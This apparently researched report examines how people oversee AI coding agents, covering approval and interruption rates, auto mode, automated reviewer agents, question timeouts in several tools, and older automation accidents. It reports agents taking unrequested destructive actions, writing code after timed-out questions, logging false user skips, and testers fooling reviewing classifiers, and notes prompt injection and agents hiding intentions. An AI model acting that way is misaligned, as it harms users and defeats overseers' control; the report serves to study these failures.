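*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists three remedies that have proved feasible at single hospitals: ranking alerts, requiring a reason for overriding a severe one, and using machine learning to suppress alerts based on how each prescriber usually responds. The last is the riskiest to copy for AI agents, because software that learned from expired countdowns could hide a notice just because the user was usually away when it appeared.

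## What usage records of AI agents show

The companies that make AI agents keep records of how people respond to their software. These records cover millions of sessions of ordinary work, far more than any experiment, but they contain only users' actions, such as clicking a button or pressing a key. They don't show what users read or overlooked.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for approval by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval, which let every action run without a prompt. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

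More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so in half of all turns the user had less time than that to notice a problem and stop the agent. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people would watch a screen for that long.

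Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they needed (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but these categories don't show how many harmful actions users stopped.

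Anthropic also estimated that 0.8% of its agents' tool calls, which are single uses of a tool such as running a command, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In the sample of 998,481 calls, that is about 8,000 actions, or an average of four for an agent that makes 500 calls. The estimate covers agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, not Claude Code, and some of the actions may have been tests with no real effect.

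### What an interruption rate can show

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it works and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The figures are evidence against experienced users turning off the prompts and leaving, because an absent user cannot interrupt. However, Anthropic reports auto-approval and interruptions separately, so the users who interrupt most may not be the ones who auto-approve.

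The interruption rate could also rise for other reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. New users have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action at the prompt. The experienced group were also unusually heavy users, since the study tracked people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day.

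More fundamentally, an interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions went unnoticed. Suppose two programmers each run 1,000 turns, ten of which are harmful, and each interrupts 90 times. Both have an interruption rate of 9%, but one stops nine of the harmful turns while the other stops only one, about as many as random interruptions would catch.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as a sign that the agent needed less help, and the rise among customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both explanations may be right, but the number of interventions is a poor measure of oversight if a rise and a fall can both be good signs.

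A company could test whether experienced users are monitoring actively by grading a random sample of turns for harm, including turns that nobody interrupted. If they are, they should stop a larger share of the harmful turns than newcomers do on similar work, and stop them before the damage. Following the same people over time would separate the effect of experience from differences between users. Records of whether the agent's window was on screen would help estimate the share of turns that users watched, and planting imitations of dangerous actions would show how many of those actions users stop. Anthropic can already link a user's sessions, but says that privacy constraints prevent it from inspecting the data by hand, so the grading would have to rely on a model or on users who agreed to share their work.

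### Objecting after the work is done

People object to finished work far more often than they interrupt work in progress. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the result, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

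Letting an agent finish is therefore weak evidence that the user agrees with what it is doing. The median turn in these logs lasted only about 20 seconds, so waiting for the result may often be easier than stopping the agent. Waiting is a reasonable habit when the result is code that the user can still change, but it does not protect against an action that takes effect immediately.

Users who object often can still miss problems. Users objected about equally often whether or not the agent wrote nearly all the code. Yet when it did, the changes users saved introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. The count comes from a program that scans for suspicious patterns, and people may use agents for different kinds of project, so the agent may not be responsible for the whole gap.

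The two sets of records differ on how often Claude Code asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns. The volunteers in the Baumann study were early adopters working on public projects, and they may have given clearer instructions or chosen different settings.

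Even attentive users cannot watch everything their agents do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. An employee who did nothing but watch one agent at a time could follow at most a sixth of those hours. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week just to read what their agents wrote.

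Requiring approval can also slow work down. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of session delays came from agents waiting for a person. These delays are not necessarily harmful, and *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

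### Prompts and standing rules

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts. In figures from August, the rate was 97%, although users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. Like doctors' overrides, these approvals do not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if one action in a hundred were harmful.

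The spread of standing rules is better evidence that people want to stop answering. These rules let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. A rule that allows any Python program permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule for shell commands. It also found that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules about as broad as the Python one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

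These rules also limit the 97% figure, which includes only the prompts that still appeared. Actions that a user's rules covered ran without notice, even in a mode that was supposed to ask first.

People do not seem to be good at writing permission rules for AI agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to supervise an agent through prompts, automatic review or rules they wrote themselves. In an initial sample of 94 participants, the self-written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than prompts did, and 19 points less than automatic review.

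When an overreaching action led to a prompt, participants approved it 40% of the time in the prompt group and 67% in the group that wrote its own rules. The rules determined which actions led to a prompt, so this gap may not mean that writing rules made people less careful. Anthropic's paid testers did far worse than the prompt group, approving 86% of dangerous commands. How well people catch errors evidently depends heavily on the task and the prompts.

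### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones.

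These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on both what the safety software flags and how often harm occurs. The invented figures below show how the same gap could appear even if both modes were equally dangerous.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions flagged for any reason | 1,000 | 2,625 |
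| Serious harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In this example, the software flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, which lowers the share of flagged sessions that are harmful. If it flagged fewer harmless sessions in auto mode, the published gap would understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic does not report what share of each mode's sessions the software flagged, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

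Users also choose their permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code manual, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users follow that advice, serious damage is more likely to be possible in manual sessions, regardless of how carefully anyone reviews them. Some of the harmful commands in manual sessions may also have run under an allow-rule, which lets commands run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules.

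The best test would be to randomly assign users to a mode and grade a random sample of all their sessions. An easier one would be to compare random samples from before and after 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users. Most people who had never chosen a mode presumably switched on that date because of the new default rather than because of their work.

### A second agent as reviewer

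OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. In the default mode in early 2026, Codex needed the user's approval for anything beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent makes that decision. The second agent considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. If it refuses, it gives a reason so that Codex can look for a safer way to do the job.

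They illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews them.
- 720 go to the reviewing agent, which approves 713, or 99%.
- Of the seven it refuses, Codex finds a safer alternative to four.
- The remaining three stop and wait for the user.

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. Across all sessions, OpenAI puts the reduction in stops at roughly 200-fold.

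The reviewing agent approves almost all requests, much as human users do, so its value depends on whether it refuses the rare harmful one. In invented test cases, it refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent under review overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of attempts to make that agent run hostile code or leak data through instructions planted in material it reads. To test whether the reviewing agent blocks ordinary work, OpenAI used requests that its staff had approved. But OpenAI also says that people approve requests without understanding them, so some of those requests may have deserved a refusal.

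Anthropic's March article reports a worse result from real work. Its classifier let through 17% of 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone too far, and blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With so few overreaching actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. These cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any harm that nobody noticed.

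In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Automating the review therefore leaves the problem of deciding how far consent extends, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with auto mode.

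Cursor, another coding tool, has adopted a similar design as the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. During testing, they looked for cases that the reviewer sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked, because this inconsistency usually meant its instructions were unclear.

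### What the user's silence means after automated review

In OpenAI's illustration, Codex consults the user about three actions in 10,000. It never asks about the other 9,997, so the user's silence isn't consent to any of them individually, or evidence that a human checked them. At most, the user has agreed in advance to let the reviewing agent decide, and how much that agreement covers depends on whether the user understands what the agent lets through. A company that uses automated review should not count a lack of objections as a second check.

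Automated review may still be safer than asking a person, and it works when everyone is asleep. In the earlier example, a reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions would leave $17 of expected damage per action, while people who catch 13.6% of them would leave $86.40.

The few requests that reach the user deserve more attention than ordinary prompts, because the reviewer has refused the action and the agent has found no acceptable alternative. But a user who has ignored the previous 3,000 actions may lack the context to answer well.

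Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system does not guarantee security. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also say the system does not defend against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. They recommend other monitoring for that risk, such as reading the agent's written reasoning.

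### Auto mode becomes the default

The August change applied to new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By early December, recent versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Claude Code still doesn't automatically approve some actions, such as commands it recognises as deleting critical folders.

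The February figures describe a product that showed new users approval prompts unless they turned them off. The prompts are now off by default, though users can turn them on. If auto-approval has risen since February, the new default could explain the increase without any growth in trust.

There is also less evidence for the other apps. According to the October announcement, its safety data cover only Claude Code. The February study warns that software is unusually easy to supervise because programmers can test code and restore an earlier version. Mistakes in other work may be impossible to undo, such as when an agent sends a letter to the wrong client.

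### Reports of damaged files

Public reports show some of the harm that usage statistics leave out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 reports, posted between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described either demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that could lead to harm.

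Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let actions run without prompts. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave too little information to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems. Prompts usually show a command rather than its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine even if the script contains code that wipes a folder, and a user who sees only the script's name can't detect this by reading more carefully.

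These counts cannot measure the risk of auto-approval, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage. The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started with permission checks off. The two groups are too different for a firm comparison, but the similar percentages are a reason not to assume that auto-approval caused a disproportionate share of the damage.

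Of the users whose reports made clear when they noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately. The true share is probably lower, since people don't report damage they haven't discovered. Some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known.

More than half of the damage stayed inside the project folder. Automated reviewers check that folder the least, because Codex can edit files there without review and Claude Code's classifier skips ordinary edits to project files.

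Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has seen which files it altered and accepts the result. If the user says nothing, the original files stay as they were. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed on hold for the user to reject. Reviewing changes after the agent finishes suits the programmers in the *SWE-chat* logs, who objected to finished work about ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. The system cannot undo an agent's reading of a password, so it asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files.

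## What coding agents do when a question goes unanswered

Agents also stop to ask their users for decisions, such as whether to change a test copy of a website or the live one. If nobody answers, the agent can wait, guess, or work on something else. In 2026, some users of coding agents did not know that the agent's questions had a time limit until it went ahead without their answer.

### Sixty seconds in Claude Code

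Claude Code asks multiple-choice questions with its AskUserQuestion tool, and it used to wait until the user answered. Version 2.1.198, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) dates to 1 July, added a timeout for users away from the keyboard, after which the agent continued if it had received no response for 60 seconds.

The developer Olaf Alders published an analysis of the program's code on 17 July. According to nocode.tech's summary, *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, the software sent the model a notice that the user might be away, with the instruction "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." For the first 40 seconds, the question looked exactly like one that would wait, and a countdown appeared only for the last 20. If the user had answered some parts of a longer question and then left, the timer submitted those answers and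 the model guessed the rest.

The release notes for that version listed 30 changes but not this one. A user, Aleksey Nogin, reported the behaviour on GitHub on 2 July. Within an hour, someone had posted a way to control the timer, using a variable that Anthropic had not documented. The report eventually drew 143 comments and 384 thumbs-up.

Anthropic reversed the default about two days after the report. According to the release notes for version 2.1.200, the agent no longer continues past an unanswered question unless the user opts in to a timeout. The new setting, askUserQuestionTimeout, accepts 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes or "never", the default.

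*I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) explains that the setting works only in a user's personal settings file. A programmer who downloads someone else's project therefore can't unknowingly pick up a timer from its files.

When the optional timer on a question expires, Claude Code submits whichever option the user has selected at that moment, or none, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026). It does not default to the option marked "Recommended". A user who selects an option, then has doubts and goes to ask a colleague, could come back to find the agent acting on that choice.

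Even the longer windows are short for someone who has left. In the 2014 study, the median time people took to notice a weekday phone message was 6.6 minutes. If they noticed an agent's questions just as slowly, a five-minute timer would expire before half of them had looked.

### The case for the timer and against it

Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who maintains the question tool, wrote on the forum Hacker News that he had made the change. He said he had received a lot of feedback that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that his colleagues had liked the timer. He apologised and agreed that the timer should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog. He wrote that he had not really intended the tool as a safety gate, but realised that it had become one for some users.

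One user replied that the problem was real. They had left Claude Code with what they hoped was an hours-long job and returned to find that it had stopped near the beginning to ask a question. A wrong guess might have wasted less of this user's time than the wait did, especially if the work was easy to redo.

Other users were at the screen but lost the chance to answer. One was still reading the text above a question when the agent accepted an option. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes the agent choosing for its author three times on 9 July while they were thinking. Version 2.1.200 was already out by then, so they were probably running an older one. The timer was meant for people who had walked away, but a user who is reading or thinking may also go a minute without pressing a key.

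Another user pointed out that the question was a last defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. If the agent asked before following such instructions, the user could refuse.

Anthropic had excluded permission prompts and plan approvals from the timer, so the headline that Claude Code "auto-approved actions" is overstated. In a session with ordinary permission checks, a risky command would still have needed approval after the agent guessed an answer. But a quarter of interactive sessions in June started with those checks off. If the agent in one of those sessions asked whether to release a change to the test site or the live one, and then guessed wrong, the user would not have been asked for permission before the release.

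nocode.tech makes this argument too, though it also promotes no-code platforms as the remedy. It doesn't report any case in which the timer destroyed data. The thumbs-up on GitHub are evidence that many people disliked the change, but they don't show how often the agent guessed wrong or what the mistakes cost.

### How a question became a safeguard

Shihipar built the question tool to find out what users wanted. It became a safeguard because some users removed the other checks and kept this one. Their choice was understandable because permission prompts are frequent and mostly about harmless commands, while a question usually concerns something the user cares about. Someone who turns off the prompts might assume the agent will still ask about anything important.

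That assumption is risky even without a timer. The model decides when to ask, so it won't ask about a danger it hasn't recognised. A question about which database to use could still make a user notice that the agent was about to change one, but only if the agent waits for an answer.

Reading the question tool's code would not have revealed that users relied on it in this way. Before shortening a wait, a developer should therefore find out what else would stop the agent. Anthropic could have counted the questions asked in sessions with permission checks off and looked at what the agent did after each one. A timer would have suited questions followed by edits to a local file, but not those followed by a release to customers.

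Favourable feedback from colleagues was a poor substitute for this. As one Hacker News commenter noted, people outside Anthropic are less likely to have the tools for long unsupervised runs. Another suggested giving new features to volunteers in a beta first, which would probably have exposed the problem sooner, although volunteers may also be unusually keen on letting agents run.

Anthropic has since added a different remedy for stalled jobs, a setting that refuses any action that would otherwise wait at a permission prompt and lets the agent continue its turn (Anthropic, 2026, changelog entry of 6 November). The agent may fail to finish the job, but the user's absence doesn't count as permission. Some of Claude Code's other dialogs do expire. If nobody answers a request to use paid credits for a particular model in time, the software cancels the request and takes no action, according to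 Anthropic's *settings reference*. That deadline doesn't apply to permission prompts or to the agent's questions.

### Codex's questions to its user

When OpenAI's Codex asks a question in Plan mode, where it works out an approach before making changes, the model can set a time limit in milliseconds. The program displaying the question may then resolve the question itself when the time runs out. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions*, describes a 60-second countdown after which Codex selects an answer. As of 31 July, Codex had no built-in setting to turn this off. One Hacker News commenter wrote that OpenAI was insisting on keeping the timer, and that some customers had added an off switch to their own copies of Codex's open-source code.

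The model includes the time limit in its request, so the agent decides how long the user overseeing it has to respond. An agent trying to finish quickly could set too short a limit without intending to evade oversight.

A company that sells tools for agents, writing under the pen name Mercer, suggests telling Codex never to set a time limit on its questions. Some users reported that this worked, but others said the countdown still appeared. A small script that deletes the time limit before the question reaches the screen is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Turning off the question tool would be simpler, but Codex might then guess instead of asking.

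For unattended jobs, Mercer advises letting the agent take the narrowest option when a choice only affects what it reads, and making it stop before it writes, deletes, buys or sends anything. The same limit would have been sensible for Claude Code's timer.

Codex can use the same type of request to ask a question and to seek permission. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Codex App Server*, it may seek approval this way when a tool from a connected app would have side effects, offering options such as "Accept" and "Decline". A developer who added a timer to every request of this type could inadvertently let silence count as approval for an action with side effects.

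OpenAI was working on a different approach, which was not yet in a stable release on 5 September. Daniel Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes a test version in which Codex continues working while its question waits. A new question shows a countdown, which disappears as soon as the user opens the question or begins to answer. Codex receives an answer only after the user confirms it. If the user skips the question, Codex gets no reply.

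Clearing the countdown would have helped the Claude Code users who were still composing an answer, but not the one who was still reading the text above the question. Continuing to work while waiting also wastes less time, but the agent may have to redo work that depends on the answer. In Vaughan's example, Codex asks whether a renamed part of a program should keep working under its old name. If it changes 200 files on the assumption that the answer is no, and the user says yes an hour later, it has to redo much of that work. The agent should spend the time on tasks that will be useful whatever the answer is.

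A question can also go unanswered because nobody can see it. OpenAI corrected its guidance for the GPT-6 Astra model so that the model relies on these questions only when the tool for asking them is available. Otherwise, in an automated run without the tool, the model might act as if it had asked someone a question.

### Made-up answers in Cursor

The coding tool Cursor has a planning mode too. Its agent needs the user's approval to switch into it, and the request for approval expires after 15 seconds. In the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user describes asking for planning mode, turning to another task, and coming back to find that the agent had treated the switch as rejected. Cursor's staff confirmed that if the request expires while the user is in another program, the software reports to the agent that the user refused.

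The agent therefore skipped the step in which the user could have checked its approach. Treating silence as "no" is usually the cautious choice, as when Temporal's example agent cancels an unapproved action. But Cursor's agent was asking to start planning, which was the more careful option, so a refusal made the job riskier. The safer default is whichever outcome changes less and is easier to reverse, whether that means "yes" or "no", and in this case it was to start planning. The user had also already asked for planning, but the software recorded a refusal the user never gave.

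Users can avoid the problem by selecting planning mode before they submit the job. They can also set Cursor to approve every change of mode automatically, but that would presumably let the agent leave planning mode without asking. System notifications can alert a user working in another program, though they don't extend the 15 seconds.

Cursor had a similar fault in the questions its agent asks during a job. In *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a user reports that unanswered questions sometimes produced the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". The agent got the same message when someone clicked "Skip".

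The user tested it by leaving eight sets of questions unanswered over about 15 hours. Each set triggered the message, after 18 minutes to more than three hours. In an earlier overnight session, the message came after about 44 seconds. Once, the agent got the message while the user was typing an answer, and never received the answer.

The cause was a dropped connection rather than a countdown. Cursor's staff explained that when the user's computer lost its connection to Cursor's servers after a period of inactivity, the software closed the question with an empty result and then converted that result into a skip, which the agent received as the user's decision.

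This could be serious if the agent asks about deleting files and then treats a question wrongly recorded as skipped as consent. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code without permission*, a user of a February 2026 version of Cursor reports that after questions timed out in planning mode, the agent began writing code and tried to apply changes to a database. Cursor's staff called it a known issue and could only suggest answering before the time ran out.

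Cursor took several attempts to fix the problem. In June, staff assured another user that recent versions no longer skipped questions automatically. That user then reported in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior and leaves the chat in a broken state* that they had left one question untouched, typed part of an answer to a second and selected an option for a third without submitting it. All three timed out, and the agent received the false skip each time. Staff later announced that, from version 3.10, the agent keeps waiting for an answer and the question stays open if the connection drops. Cursor did not add a separate message for timeouts because it expected these changes to prevent false skips.

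### Telling the agent that nobody answered

A user who clicks "Skip" has seen the question and left the choice to the agent, which gives the agent some permission, though it may not cover everything the agent could do next. A dropped connection gives no such permission, even if it produces the same skip message. Suppose an agent receives 100 identical skip messages, 10 from users who clicked the button and 90 from dropped connections. If it treats every message as permission, it will be wrong 90 times, and even a more capable model could not reliably tell the two cases apart from the messages alone.

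Software should therefore tell the agent that nobody answered and never supply an answer on the user's behalf. It could also report how long the question was on screen and whether the user had started to respond. If the user was halfway through typing, the agent would have good reason to wait longer.

False answers also make the record inaccurate. Another Cursor user found that the agent had written in the conversation that the user skipped its questions, and had then changed files, while the questions were still on the screen. Anyone who investigated a mistake in those files would read that the user had chosen not to answer, whereas a log of expired timers would show only that time had run out.

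Claude Code's July message was more accurate, since it reported that there had been no response. The problem was its instruction to proceed, which applied regardless of the stakes. An accurate report is useful only if the agent may act on it by asking again, doing unrelated work or stopping. The Cursor user who ran the eight tests addressed this with a rule instructing the agent to ignore the skip message, repeat the question as ordinary text and end its turn, so that nothing more happens until the user replies.

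Other software can also supply answers that appear to come from the user. Since 9 November, Claude Code has rejected an answer from a program that is running it if the answer sets an undocumented field for the away-from-keyboard timeout. In cloud sessions of Anthropic's Cowork app, add-on scripts can no longer replace a user's answer before the model reads it.

### Plans that no human approves

Google's coding agent, Jules, treats silence as approval of a whole plan. It shows the plan before writing any code, and the user can open each step, ask for changes or approve it. *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that if the user navigates away, Jules will eventually approve the plan on a timer, "So there is no need to babysit." Simmons's conditions require that the user know when the chance to object will end, but a user who relies on the guide can't tell, because it doesn't give the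 length of the timer.

Jules's timer also applies to the users least likely to have read the plan, since Google describes it as being for those who leave. Devin's thirty seconds, by contrast, begin when a user may still be looking. Jules's approach is convenient for someone who always meant to inspect the finished code.

Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (January 2026) describes a second agent that stands in for the human reviewer. Before Jules runs any code, this agent criticises and refines every plan that does not require human intervention. Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates, with slightly slower planning. If that is a relative reduction, about 18 tasks would fail for every 20 that failed before.

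That improvement is useful for plans that would otherwise go unreviewed. The critic can correct a bad approach before the agent starts work on it, whereas Codex's auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode judge individual actions. But a lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because a plan that fixes a bug and also deletes a colleague's data could count as a success if Google measures only whether the fix works. Google also doesn't compare the critic with human reviewers, which it could do by planting harmful steps in plans.

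| Product and request | Window | What the software takes silence to mean | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code question, version 2.1.198 | 60 seconds | The agent should use its own judgement | Only with an undocumented variable |
| Claude Code question, from version 2.1.200 | None by default; 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes if the user opts in | Nothing by default; with a timer, the option selected at that moment, if any | Yes |
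| Codex question in Plan mode, July 2026 | 60 seconds, if the model sets a limit | Codex may select an answer | No built-in setting, but users can install a script |
| Cursor request to switch mode | 15 seconds | The user refused | Users can choose the mode beforehand or approve all switches automatically |
| Cursor question, before the fix in version 3.10 | Unpredictable, from 44 seconds to over 3 hours in one user's reports | The user chose to skip it | Only by giving the agent a rule to ask again |
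| Cursor question, from version 3.10 | None | Nothing; the agent waits | No timer to change |
| Jules plan | A timer of unstated length if the user leaves | The user approves | Google's guide describes no setting |
| Devin plan | 30 seconds by default | The user approves | Yes |

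## Accidents and failures in which someone had been told

Users of coding tools who missed a countdown mostly lost time or the chance to make a decision themselves. Notices have also failed to prevent much more serious harm. US missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a trading firm lost more than $460 million, and a state agency made about 44,000 fraud findings that it later reversed. In each case, someone had received a warning or a question before the harm was complete.

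### Two aircraft over Iraq

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at hostile ones. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the psychologist John Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work with the system to describe two Patriot modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot (ask-and-wait). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (notify-and-proceed).

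During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft and killed three people. A crew chose to fire at one, and the system fired at the other automatically.

The crew fired at a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer misidentified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and displayed it as flying straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent the Tornado an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

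The Tornado's silence was misleading because its transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could see little of the surrounding air traffic and had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit.

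The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. The British investigators concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had good reason to think that waiting was dangerous, because a real missile would have hit them. They had also followed their rules of engagement.

Operators' training also made approval more likely. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Army tests had found that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this, so crews were unlikely to recognise such an error within a minute.

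After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This in effect added an approval step to a notify-and-proceed system.

The approval step failed when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile searched for a target, found no ballistic missile, and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

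Hawley thinks that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Either way, the order was not meant as permission to fire. Software for AI agents could have the same flaw. A programmer might reconnect a paused agent to a database just to look at the agent's queue, and accidentally start the deletions waiting in it. A control that ends a pause should show which actions will start immediately, and ideally require separate approval for them.

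An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18. The director came close to being the "liability sponge" that Fink warned about.

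Lack of time was part of the problem. Hawley says ballistic missile engagements are too complex and fast for people to take part in directly. The general who asked him to study the accidents described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Drivers can often brake within a few seconds of an alert, but a Patriot operator had to work out whether the radar track was real.

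The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. It thought this approach was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq, where there were 41,000 coalition aircraft flights and nine ballistic missile engagements in the same period. It recommended giving operators more control.

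More control also slows the response. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force banned Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. No more missiles came, so the delay hurt nobody. Before the ban, Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. A rule requiring approval for every shot might have saved the F/A-18 but let some of those missiles through.

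US policy already required people to keep "positive human control" of such weapons. In Hawley's experience, officials often considered this requirement met if somebody was sitting at the controls. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whichever mode it is in.

### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its staff had almost an hour and a half to find a software fault before the stock market opened. Knight later settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission without admitting or denying the findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

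In the days before, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new code started Power Peg there.

Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the program that counted those shares and did not retest the rest. If Power Peg started again, it would keep sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

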